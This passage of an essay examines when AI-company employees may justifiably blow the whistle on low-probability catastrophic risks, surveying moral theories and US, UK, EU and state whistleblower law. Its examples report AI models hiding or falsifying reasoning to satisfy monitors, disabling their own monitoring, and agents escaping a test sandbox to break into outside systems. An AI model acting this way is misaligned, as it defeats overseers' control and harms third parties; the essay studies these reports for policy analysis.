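Davis proposes a complicity theory instead. An employee must speak out if she works voluntarily for a legitimate organisation, learns through her work that it is doing something seriously wrong, and justifiably and correctly believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals what she knows. On this account, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have made him part of his company's attempt to mislead the commission.

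Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the standard account. He argues that Davis's paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of that account or misreadings of famous cases, including *Challenger*. We can fit Boisjoly into the account fairly naturally, because the remaining shuttles had the same kind of seals, and a commission that didn't know why *Challenger* was lost might have let another crew fly with them. But then the relevant harm is a possible future accident, not the one that killed *Challenger*'s crew. This supports reading the criterion as requiring only threatened harm.

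Kline mainly objects that complicity theory can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure can damage a company's reputation, eliminate jobs and lower shareholder value. If the only purpose of whistleblowing were to keep the employee from being complicit, the public would have little reason to accept that damage. The objection is weaker against the risk-as-wrong reading, because people have an obvious interest in learning that a company is putting their lives at risk.

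Under complicity theory, employees of the same AI company would also have different duties to speak about the same wrong. An engineer whose test report will help justify a reckless release may have a duty to speak, but an accountant who comes across the same report may not, because her work contributes much less to the release. Davis's theory is mainly about who must speak, while the serious-harm criterion is about whether the conduct is bad enough to disclose.

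### Showing that the risk is unjustified

An employee can meet the serious-harm criterion before any catastrophe happens if the wrong she discloses is exposing people to the risk. A company that releases a model after skipping its safety tests has already done that, and she can be right about it even if no catastrophe follows. But she then has the different burden of showing that the risk was serious on the evidence the company had, and that the company had no adequate justification for imposing it.

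The timing of the disclosure still matters. Telling Target about the roulette would frighten her without making her any safer, since Shooter will never do it again. Similarly, an employee who reveals a reckless test that ended safely years ago may damage her company without protecting anybody. She has a much better case for disclosure if the model is still in use or the company is likely to take the same risk again.

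A developer might answer that the benefits of AI justify the risk, and this can be a good argument. For a person with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by about five months, so she might reasonably accept it in return for medicines that would give her an extra year. A patient with a fatal disease might accept a much higher risk.

But benefits justify only the risks that people have to take to get them. In the earlier example of the shortened tests, the release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe with full testing and 11 in 10,000 without it. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that full testing would take a month. Nearly all the model's benefits would still be available a month later, so the company has to show that getting the model one month sooner justifies the extra 1 in 1,000 risk. That is 1,000 micromorts for each person, more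 than the risk from eight years of American road travel. Some patients might die during that month for lack of a treatment, but the company would need evidence that its model would save them.

The developer's other likely defence is that a rival would release something just as dangerous anyway. Bowen discusses a similar case in which Ann shoots Beth, but Anna would have done so if Ann hadn't. Beth is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, yet most people would say that Ann harmed her. The fact that someone else would have done the same is a poor excuse for killing someone, and no better an excuse for risking people's lives.

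The defence is stronger if the company would make everyone safer by releasing first. If its release carries a 1% risk and would displace a rival's that carries 3%, going ahead lowers the danger, and an employee who stopped it could do harm. But this depends on the company being more careful than its rival. If the employee can show that it skipped its tests to release first, she has evidence against this defence.

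## What do whistleblower laws require when the harm has not happened?

An employee who can show that her company put people at unjustified risk may have a strong moral case for disclosing it and still lose her job for doing so. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws were little use to the AI employees who signed the 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet".

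Some laws also protect people who report a danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law. These laws have their own versions of the serious-harm criterion, and judges have had to decide how likely and how near the danger must be. Some of the most detailed rulings concern US government employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants. It doesn't apply to private AI companies, but newer AI laws and bills use very similar wording.

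### "Substantial and specific danger"

The 1989 Act protects an employee who discloses what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, of certain kinds of mismanagement, or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The leading case on the last phrase involves Teresa Chambers, who became chief of the US Park Police in 2002. The next year, the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force. She told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that she had too few officers to keep people safe. The Interior Department put her on leave and dismissed her in July 2004.

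The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints of retaliation, at first treated her statements as one side of a policy disagreement. It would have protected them only if no reasonable person could have defended the budget decision. The Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions, rejected this test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The judges accepted that almost any decision about a police budget could be said to put somebody at risk, but they held that an employee may report a danger created by a policy even if the policy is open to debate.

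The court then listed factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough: how likely the harm is, when it may occur and how bad it would be. Harm in the near future counts much more than harm in the distant future. If the danger could lead to harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions", the employee gets no protection.

The judges added that likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is *specific*, while its potential consequences affect whether it is *substantial*, and an employee must show both. On the most natural reading, the size of a catastrophe can't make up for its low probability, because it makes the danger more substantial but no more specific. This puts the federal test closer to the strict reading of the serious-harm criterion than to the expected-harm reading, although the court never required harm to be more likely than not. The court also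 asked when the harm would occur, not when the last good opportunity to prevent it would pass, which weakens the case of an employee whose company is about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

Congress may have intended broader protection. According to a 1978 Senate report that the court quoted, the law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who says that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment.

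The engineer's complaint is much more detailed, but the harm he fears isn't probable. A 1975 US government study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. If the inadequate cooling system makes a meltdown ten times as likely, the chance is 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 2% over 40 years. An employee of an AI company can reasonably argue that a law meant to protect this engineer doesn't require probable harm. She would still have to explain why the court's words about "improbable conditions" don't exclude her. Perhaps the best answer is that the engineer reports a defect that already exists, so the danger is real now even though an accident is unlikely.

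Chambers eventually won, largely because some of the harm had already happened. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit protected her statement that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. In the earlier cases the court reviewed, the employees who succeeded had shown either past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. One, a body armour designer, had warned that real mines were far more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for.

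The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011) then sorted through her other statements:

| What Chambers said | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks because officers had moved to the monuments | Yes | It had already happened |
| Officers on one parkway had to ignore drunk drivers, because an arrest would take both of them off the road | Yes | It had already happened |
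| Officers were working 12-hour shifts with few breaks | No | She gave no example of a resulting danger |
| She feared that a visitor or employee would come to harm | No | Too vague |
| Understaffing would "almost surely" cost a life or destroy a national monument | No | Too speculative |

The Board also protected some of her general remarks, such as her complaint that safety in the parks was declining, because they summed up her detailed ones. It ordered the department to cancel her dismissal. The Associated Press (2011) reported that she would return to her old post on 31 January, six and a half years after losing it.

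### The engineer who warned about nuclear detection

Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the US Department of Energy, worked on satellite equipment that detects nuclear explosions. In January 2014 he told his supervisor that the government needed a third version of one such instrument, SABRS3. That summer he reported that he had started work on fitting it to an Air Force satellite. The supervisor replied that he was thinking of ending the funding because he didn't want their agency to be stuck paying for SABRS3 for the next 20 years. Standley later applied to become director of the office and didn't get the job. He claimed his supervisor had worked against him because of what he had said about SABRS3.

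In *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017, reproduced on FindLaw), the Federal Circuit ruled against Standley. He first argued that cancelling SABRS3 would violate a 2008 law requiring the country to maintain its ability to detect nuclear explosions from space. The judges answered that the law gives this duty to the Secretary of Defense, not the Energy Department, and doesn't require any particular instrument. They considered funding SABRS3 a policy question for several agencies to settle together.

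Standley also argued that losing the ability to detect nuclear explosions would endanger the public. The Board accepted that weaker detection could affect public health and safety, but found that he had not alleged "quantifiable potential harm or likelihood of harm" and so had shown only a possibility of harm at some undefined time. His case therefore ended without a hearing on whether anyone had retaliated against him.

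The decision has limited weight as precedent, and it does not show that every whistleblower must quantify the risk. Standley did not challenge the Board's findings about harm when he appealed, and the judges had already classed his complaint as a policy dispute, so they had little reason to examine those findings.

A general warning of extinction would probably fail the same test, though. "This company's research could end in human extinction" gives no probability and no date. Adding a probability might not help. Chambers said that a death or a ruined monument was almost certain, but the Board rejected her prediction, and nothing else in her message gave anyone a way to judge it. An employee who wrote "has a 10% chance of ending" instead of "could end" would have the same problem. Even if she gave excellent reasons for the 10%, her employer could reply that an outcome with a 10% chance is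 improbable.

A more encouraging precedent is *Johnston v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2008), which the Federal Circuit cited when it ruled for Chambers. Johnston worked for an agency that transports nuclear weapons, and she objected to a plan to give responsibility for safety to people without the right training and experience. No accident had happened, and few people would have called one likely. But she described in detail how demanding and risky the agency's training was, and the court held that this was enough for the Board to hear her case, though she could still lose. She got further than Standley, who also warned about a nuclear safeguard, because she could explain how a particular change would make particular work more dangerous.

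An employee of an AI company could follow Johnston's example if the company replaced its experienced safety testers with untrained ones. Her complaint would be stronger if she could point to a past event. Suppose a monitoring system stopped four unauthorised actions by a model in March, and the company removed the system in April to save money. A complaint about the removal would resemble the one about two officers doing the work of four, and she could make it without predicting a catastrophe.

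### A reasonable belief about an improbable harm

Whistleblower laws seldom require an employee to be right. Under the US federal test, as the Federal Circuit describes it, her belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" *could* reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that she knew or could easily have found out. In Chambers's case, the court gave weight to her expertise in public safety and to her supervisor's admission that staffing could affect traffic accidents. A safety researcher at an AI company would have similar advantages, particularly if her managers had admitted in writing that a safeguard was weak.

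How sure a whistleblower must be that a danger exists is a separate question from how likely that danger must be to cause harm. Suppose an engineer has good evidence that a model's monitoring doesn't work, and puts the chance of this at 70%. If she is right, releasing the model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, so she puts the overall chance of catastrophe from this failure at 0.7%.

A rule that protects reasonable beliefs helps her if she is 70% confident that the monitoring is flawed. If a law protects reports of serious risks, she keeps her protection even if the monitoring turns out to work perfectly, because she had good grounds for doubting it. But if a law protects only reports of *likely* harm, the rule doesn't help her, because she puts the chance of harm at only 1%, even though she considers that risk far too high to accept.

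A reasonable-belief standard addresses uncertainty about facts, such as whether a test took place or a safeguard works. Campaigners and lawmakers sometimes present it as the answer to uncertainty about AI, but it can't turn a small risk into a large one. Whether an employee who honestly reports a 1% risk has any protection still depends on the wording of the harm condition.

A disinterested observer who knew the surveys of AI researchers could easily share an employee's general fear of AI, but the surveys don't show that her company's next release endangers anybody.

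### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of failure. One kind is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". A danger to one person is enough, even if nobody has broken the law.

In *Kraus v Penson plc* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted the word "likely" in the case of a man who had warned a company that its planned redundancies might break employment law. The tribunal held that a possibility or risk of a breach was not enough. The worker had to reasonably believe that a breach was "probable or more probable than not". The Court of Appeal later rejected the part of the ruling about workers who are mistaken about what the law requires, but not the interpretation of "likely".

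The clause on health and safety covers people who are likely to be *endangered*, not just those likely to be harmed, so the engineer with the broken monitor may have a case even if tribunals give "likely" the same meaning there. A drunk driver endangers everyone he passes, although he will probably get home without hitting anyone. If a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as a danger, the engineer needs to believe only that the release will probably expose people to it, and she is 70% sure that it will. *Kraus* doesn't settle this, because it was about whether a company would break employment law, and the tribunal had no reason to distinguish between a danger and the harm that might follow. A tribunal could still decide that a 1% chance of an unprecedented event is too speculative to be a danger.

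British law sets extra conditions for telling the public. A worker who goes to the press must normally show, for instance, that she had already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or that she feared retaliation or the destruction of evidence. She need not show this if the failure is "exceptionally serious" and going to the press is reasonable. Even then, she must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. The size of the harm therefore affects where she may take her information, but not the meaning of "likely".

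The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including breaches that have not happened yet but are "very likely to occur". Danger matters if they want to go public without first reporting to an authority. Article 15 allows this if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as in an emergency or where there is "a risk of irreversible damage".

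This wording suits AI much better than the American test does. The danger can be manifest instead of imminent, so the harm needn't be close. A risk of irreversible damage is enough, which would include the release of a dangerous model that nobody could recall. The employee needs grounds to believe only that the breach may pose such a danger. But she can't rely on this wording if the company is taking a grave risk legally.

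The EU AI Act narrows that gap. From August 2026, its Article 87 extends the Directive to breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since late 2025. Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health and safety. A developer that skips the assessment breaks the law even if its model never hurts anyone. An employee who reports this has to show that the assessment was missing or inadequate, but can leave officials to judge how likely a catastrophe is.

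### California's threshold of 50 people

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first US state law to protect AI employees who report catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, sets out its provisions. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has to clear several hurdles:

1. She must be a "covered employee", meaning that she is responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" at a developer of the largest models.
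2. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety".
3. That danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
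4. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.
5. She must tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a covered colleague with power to deal with the problem.

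The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. It requires a *risk* that many people will die, and a risk can be "foreseeable and material" without being likely. On its face, this lets an employee report a 1% chance of mass death. But the law also requires a "specific and substantial danger", the federal phrase with its adjectives reversed. If California's courts follow the Federal Circuit, they might refuse to protect warnings about improbable harm. They don't have to follow it, and there is a good argument that they shouldn't, because a legislature that defined catastrophic *risk* presumably meant to include events that may never happen.

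Setting a minimum size for the harm can also produce odd results. A release with a 90% chance of killing 40 people falls outside the definition, while one with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 may fall inside it, even though the expected death tolls are 36 and ten. LawAI complains that the law seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as not bad enough to report, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a threat of significant harm to one person. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not qualify either. A cyberattack directed by a human is also excluded, however large.

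LawAI mainly objects that catastrophic risk is a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar", and that employees who can't tell whether they have cleared it will keep quiet. The criticism is strongest for middling dangers. An employee who thinks a flaw could cause a serious factory accident may have no idea whether it would injure 20 people or 200. An employee who fears extinction knows the harm would pass the 50-person threshold, but she can't easily know whether a court would call the risk "material", and she would lose her job long before the court decided. LawAI acknowledges that "reasonable cause to believe" is a fairly generous standard, but an employee can use it with confidence only if she knows what she must have reasonable cause to believe.

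It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the phrase could be broad enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrow enough to include only part of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

The engineer in the earlier example, whose model switched off its logging software, probably counts as a covered employee under the law. A model that disables its own monitoring may well be evading its developer's control. She would still need a credible account of how this could kill more than 50 people in one incident.

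The engineer may have an easier route. SB 53 protects *every* employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53 itself. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve harm that has already occurred. The exception is when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out the behaviour. If the engineer's case fits this description and the company hasn't reported it, she can report the company's failure to do so.

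SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. An employee who knows that her company skipped a test it had promised can report the violation without estimating the chance of disaster. This is probably the law's most useful protection for people worried about low-probability catastrophes. Companies write their own frameworks, though, so a company can weaken this protection by promising little.

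### The federal bill and other states

Congress has been considering a nationwide law for AI workers, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026 and describes it as still pending.

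As introduced, the U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting an "AI violation". The term includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. Protected reports could go to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a responsible person at the company, but the bill doesn't mention the press.

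The bill covers far more people than SB 53 and has no threshold of 50 deaths. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to pass it, ideally in a stronger form, and praises its reasonable-belief standard and explicit coverage of substantial dangers. But courts have already interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger", and judges often presume that Congress means to keep an existing interpretation when it reuses a phrase. A company could then cite *Chambers* against anyone who reported an improbable catastrophe, and *Standley* against anyone who gave no probability. The words "may pose" help the employee a little, since they can be read to cover an uncertain danger, but a judge could easily disregard them.

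The same bill treats security flaws differently: it would protect reports of any lapse that "could potentially allow" somebody to steal advanced AI technology. The employee wouldn't have to show that a theft was likely or that it would hurt anyone. If Congress is willing to protect warnings about a merely possible theft, it is hard to see why it should demand much more from employees who warn of mass death.

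Congress could remove the problem by adding a short provision to the bill stating that a danger may be substantial and specific even if the harm is improbable, provided the harm would be grave enough and the employee identifies the conduct that creates the risk. This would protect the reactor engineer described in the 1978 Senate report and AI employees in the same position.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 addressed "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act's wording close to California's. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and of what they reasonably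 believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law also covers former employees and independent contractors.

Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI safety law, SB 315. Since 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable belief, because an honest employee can have it even if her reasons are poor. But the Act uses the same description of the danger as the other laws, so an employee who reports an improbable harm may have the same trouble under it.

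Federal law may replace the state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would set national safety and incident-reporting rules for the most powerful models. The office of one of its authors says it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A hearing could take place in November. SB 53's reporting rights depend on state rules that the bill could replace. If that happened without equivalent protection for whistleblowers, employees in California could lose the simple option of reporting that their company broke its own framework.

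### Should the threshold be lower?

The case for a lower threshold starts from courts' preference for evidence of past harm. Chambers won because traffic accidents had already increased. Favouring past harm works for traffic, because a few early accidents can reveal a danger in time to prevent more. But when no smaller harms precede a catastrophe, this rule protects employees only after their warnings have lost most of their value.

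Whistleblower laws stop an employer from punishing a worker, and most of those described here protect her only if she tells a manager or an official. It would be strange to require near-certainty of harm for such limited protection.

The best argument against a low threshold, and the one that worried the judges in *Chambers*, is that employees could use it to contest ordinary policy decisions. Almost every decision at an AI company affects safety to some extent, including how many testers it hires and how fast it releases models. If any sincere fear about such a decision counted, an employee who lost an internal argument could turn it into a protected disclosure, and her managers would struggle to run the company. An earlier court held that the 1989 Act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy". The worry is serious at companies where many employees think the whole enterprise could end in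 disaster.

Employees might also abuse a low threshold. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could send a regulator a vague warning and then claim retaliation. US federal law already deals with much of this problem, because an agency that dismisses a whistleblower can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them without the disclosure. But that standard is hard to meet, and a company might keep an incompetent employee to avoid a trial.

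Too many weak reports could keep a regulator from finding the good ones. Suppose a regulator can investigate 100 reports a year. Under a high threshold it gets 50, of which ten reveal a real danger, and it finds all ten. Under a low threshold it gets 500, of which 20 reveal a real danger. If it picks 100 at random, it will find only four of those 20 on average, leaving the public less safe even though more employees spoke up.

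Instead of picking from all the reports at random, the regulator can first set aside those that don't identify a particular fault, missing test or broken safeguard. Suppose this leaves 150 reports, including 18 of the 20 real dangers. If the regulator investigates 100 of these at random, it will find 12 of the dangers on average, which is better than under the high threshold. These figures are invented to illustrate why specificity is a better filter than probability. An official can see at once whether a report identifies something to check, but neither she nor the employee can say with confidence whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%.

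This kind of specificity also addresses most of the worry about policy disputes. A regulator can confirm a report that "we released the model before anyone had explained why it disabled its monitoring," so the law can protect that report without requiring a forecast of harm. This holds even if the employee makes the report because she thinks the company is moving too fast. The law can still leave that opinion to the managers, since it concerns how to run the company.

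A threshold can also depend on who receives the report, as it already does under British and European rules. A report to a regulator could qualify for protection at a much lower probability of harm than a disclosure to the press. The lower threshold would do little good unless the regulator could act on the report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer hasn't broken the law, so an employee there could keep her job after disclosing a grave but lawful risk that nobody has the power to reduce.

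## Which AI warnings would meet the criterion?

Most of the AI insiders who made news in 2026 revealed little confidential information. They gave their opinions about dangers that people already discuss in public. An employee needs the serious-harm criterion mainly to justify breaking a confidence, so if she breaks none, it hardly matters whether the danger meets it.

### What insiders have revealed

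Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They warned of risks ranging from worse inequality to a loss of control over AI systems, which they thought could lead to human extinction. They cited public statements by companies, governments and other experts as evidence, but disclosed no test result or incident. They complained that the companies knew far more about the risks than they were required to share, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking out.

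The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to voice concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets, and to be safe from retaliation if they published confidential information after other processes had failed. The information would only have to be "risk-related", with no minimum size or probability for the harm. Almost any fact about an AI model bears on some risk, so a company could reasonably want a harm condition as well.

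The request about criticism matters even to people who reveal no secrets, because a non-disparagement agreement can make an honest opinion a breach of contract. Breaking such an agreement still needs much less justification than publishing a confidential document.

The warnings Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and afterwards, were also mainly opinion. In posts quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked for three years in total, of "gambling with our lives". On 5 October he told the New York City Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI, which could end in extinction (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

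If Coxon is right, and if losing control of AI counts as a serious harm, the danger he described meets even the strict reading. But the danger comes from a whole industry, and he wasn't exposing a specific act by one company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He had been there for only four months. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reports that he also told interviewers he had no reason to doubt the sincerity of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He called both companies irresponsible, but in Bok's terms his warning was much more dissent than accusation.

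Coxon came closest to breaking a confidence when he repeated what his colleagues said in private, including that the next year or two would be "crunch time". Some were pleased. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* quotes an internal message in which an Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. Telling the public that AI researchers are frightened does little harm, so it doesn't need much justification.

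David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI and published an essay about it in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, was better placed to reveal secrets. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's method for judging whether a model is too risky to release. He argued that regular failures are inevitable because OpenAI releases systems, finds problems and then improves its safeguards. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. The incidents he cited were already public. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

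Later reports contain more inside information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Employees who described such tests to a reporter probably breached confidentiality. Their accounts gave the public a good reason to ask questions, but the article doesn't identify the models or give any failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the behaviour was or whether the companies have since fixed it.

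Outsiders can't apply the serious-harm criterion to an alleged leak without knowing what it contained. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking its model designs to an outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information, and OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two other researchers over alleged leaks, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what information was involved.

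Balesni feared that new designs would make it harder for people to see how a model reasons. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with the outside researcher, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. If so, he warned about a type of design without revealing how any particular model works.

### Four cases

The criterion matters more when an employee knows something the public doesn't. The table gives a verdict on four cases, three of which involve confidential facts, assuming the employee is right about those facts. The legal column covers whether a US court would find a "substantial and specific danger", under the interpretation federal courts have used for civil servants. An employee may have a separate claim if the company broke a law.

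| Case | Strict | Expected-harm | Precautionary | Risk-as-wrong | US legal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and reveals nothing confidential | No | Only if she can tie part of the risk to her employer | Not without a credible mechanism | Arguable | No |
| 2. A company conceals a test in which its model gave serious help towards a mass-casualty weapon | Probably not | Usually, unless people can get the same help elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Probably |
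| 3. A company has not reported that its AI agents acted on outside systems without authorisation | Yes for the intrusion, no for a catastrophe | Yes, for a limited disclosure | Only with a credible path to catastrophe | Yes, if the company had reason to expect it | Perhaps |
| 4. An internal assessment gives a planned training run a 1% chance of loss of control | No | Yes | Yes, if it describes a credible mechanism | Yes, once the company decides to go ahead | Doubtful |

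### A 10% chance of extinction

A 10% chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths, but the researcher's figure is for AI as a whole. To meet the criterion on the expected-harm reading, she has to attribute some of that risk to her employer. A rough argument would be enough, since even a thousandth of the risk would be 820,000 expected deaths, but the claim that AI might kill everyone doesn't connect any of the risk to her employer.

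The number also fails the precautionary reading because it includes no account of how the catastrophe would happen. Coxon went a little further on CNN, saying that if much more capable AIs acted as independently as the agents that had recently hacked another company, they could attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons. This partly describes a mechanism, but he also said that current models pose no risk of extinction, so his account depends on what future systems will be able to do.

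The risk-as-wrong reading is more favourable because it depends on what a company had reason to believe, and some people at Anthropic have been frank about that. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, said in reply to Coxon's posts that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. A company whose leaders believe this and keep building more powerful systems is knowingly exposing people to a grave risk. According to Coxon, Anthropic justifies this on the grounds that nobody else will act responsibly if it doesn't get there first. Whether that is good enough is a matter for public debate, which anyone can join without inside information.

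Her warning is probably also too general for the US legal test, so whistleblower law might not protect her if her company fired her for it, even though what she did needed little justification.

### A concealed weapons test

Suppose a company finds in a test that its new model gives serious help to people trying to make a weapon that could kill thousands, and leaves the result out of its safety report. The test shows what the model can do, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials, do difficult practical work and avoid the police. An employee who knows about the test usually can't say that an attack is more likely than not, so their warning wouldn't meet the criterion under the strict reading.

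Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that releasing the model leads to an attack that kills 100,000 people. On the expected-harm reading, that is 500 expected deaths. If the employee thinks she would need to save at least 100 lives to justify breaking her promise, her disclosure needs at least a 20% chance of preventing the attack. It might well have that chance if the company would have to fix its safeguards once a regulator knew about the result.

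These numbers depend on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. If he could get the same help from a textbook or a rival's model, the extra risk might be close to zero. The employee also needs to know whether the company tested the model with its safeguards on. If they were off, the danger depends on whether the safeguards work and whether anyone could steal the model. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (The Indian Express) reports that some OpenAI staff had long argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. An employee who knew about both weak security and a dangerous test result would have a much better case than one who knew only about the test.

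The precautionary reading fits this case because the test shows much of how the harm could happen. The risk-as-wrong reading fits even better, because the company can't claim that a government permitted a danger it hid from officials.

US law is also relatively favorable to the whistleblower. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers this kind of help, and hiding the test result may itself break the state's law. A company could still argue that any attack was too improbable to be a "specific" danger, but a particular test result is much less speculative than a general fear of extinction.

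### An unreported incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the restricted environment where OpenAI was testing them, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later found that one of its models had also retrieved internal files and credentials from an Australian government system in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. OpenAI said that no individual medical records were involved.

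In their opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah complain that OpenAI disclosed the July incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They add that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. They campaign for whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked.

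To meet the strict reading, an employee who knew about an incident during those weeks would only have had to show that it was serious. She wouldn't have had to predict anything, because the intrusion had already happened. A break-in harms the company whose systems were entered, and that company can change its passwords and repair the weakness to limit the damage only if somebody tells it. This seems serious enough to justify telling the victim or a regulator, but not nearly serious enough to justify publishing OpenAI's technical secrets.

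The risk-as-wrong reading also depends on whether the company had reason to expect the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about inadequate security months before the agents escaped. The executives replied that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. If the report is right, OpenAI risked harm to other people's systems to save time, after its staff had warned it. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

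American courts prefer evidence of past harm, which helps this employee. But the law requires a danger to public health or safety, and a break-in at a software company might not qualify. An intrusion into the systems of a hospital or power grid would qualify much more easily.

### Is a small harm evidence of a catastrophe?

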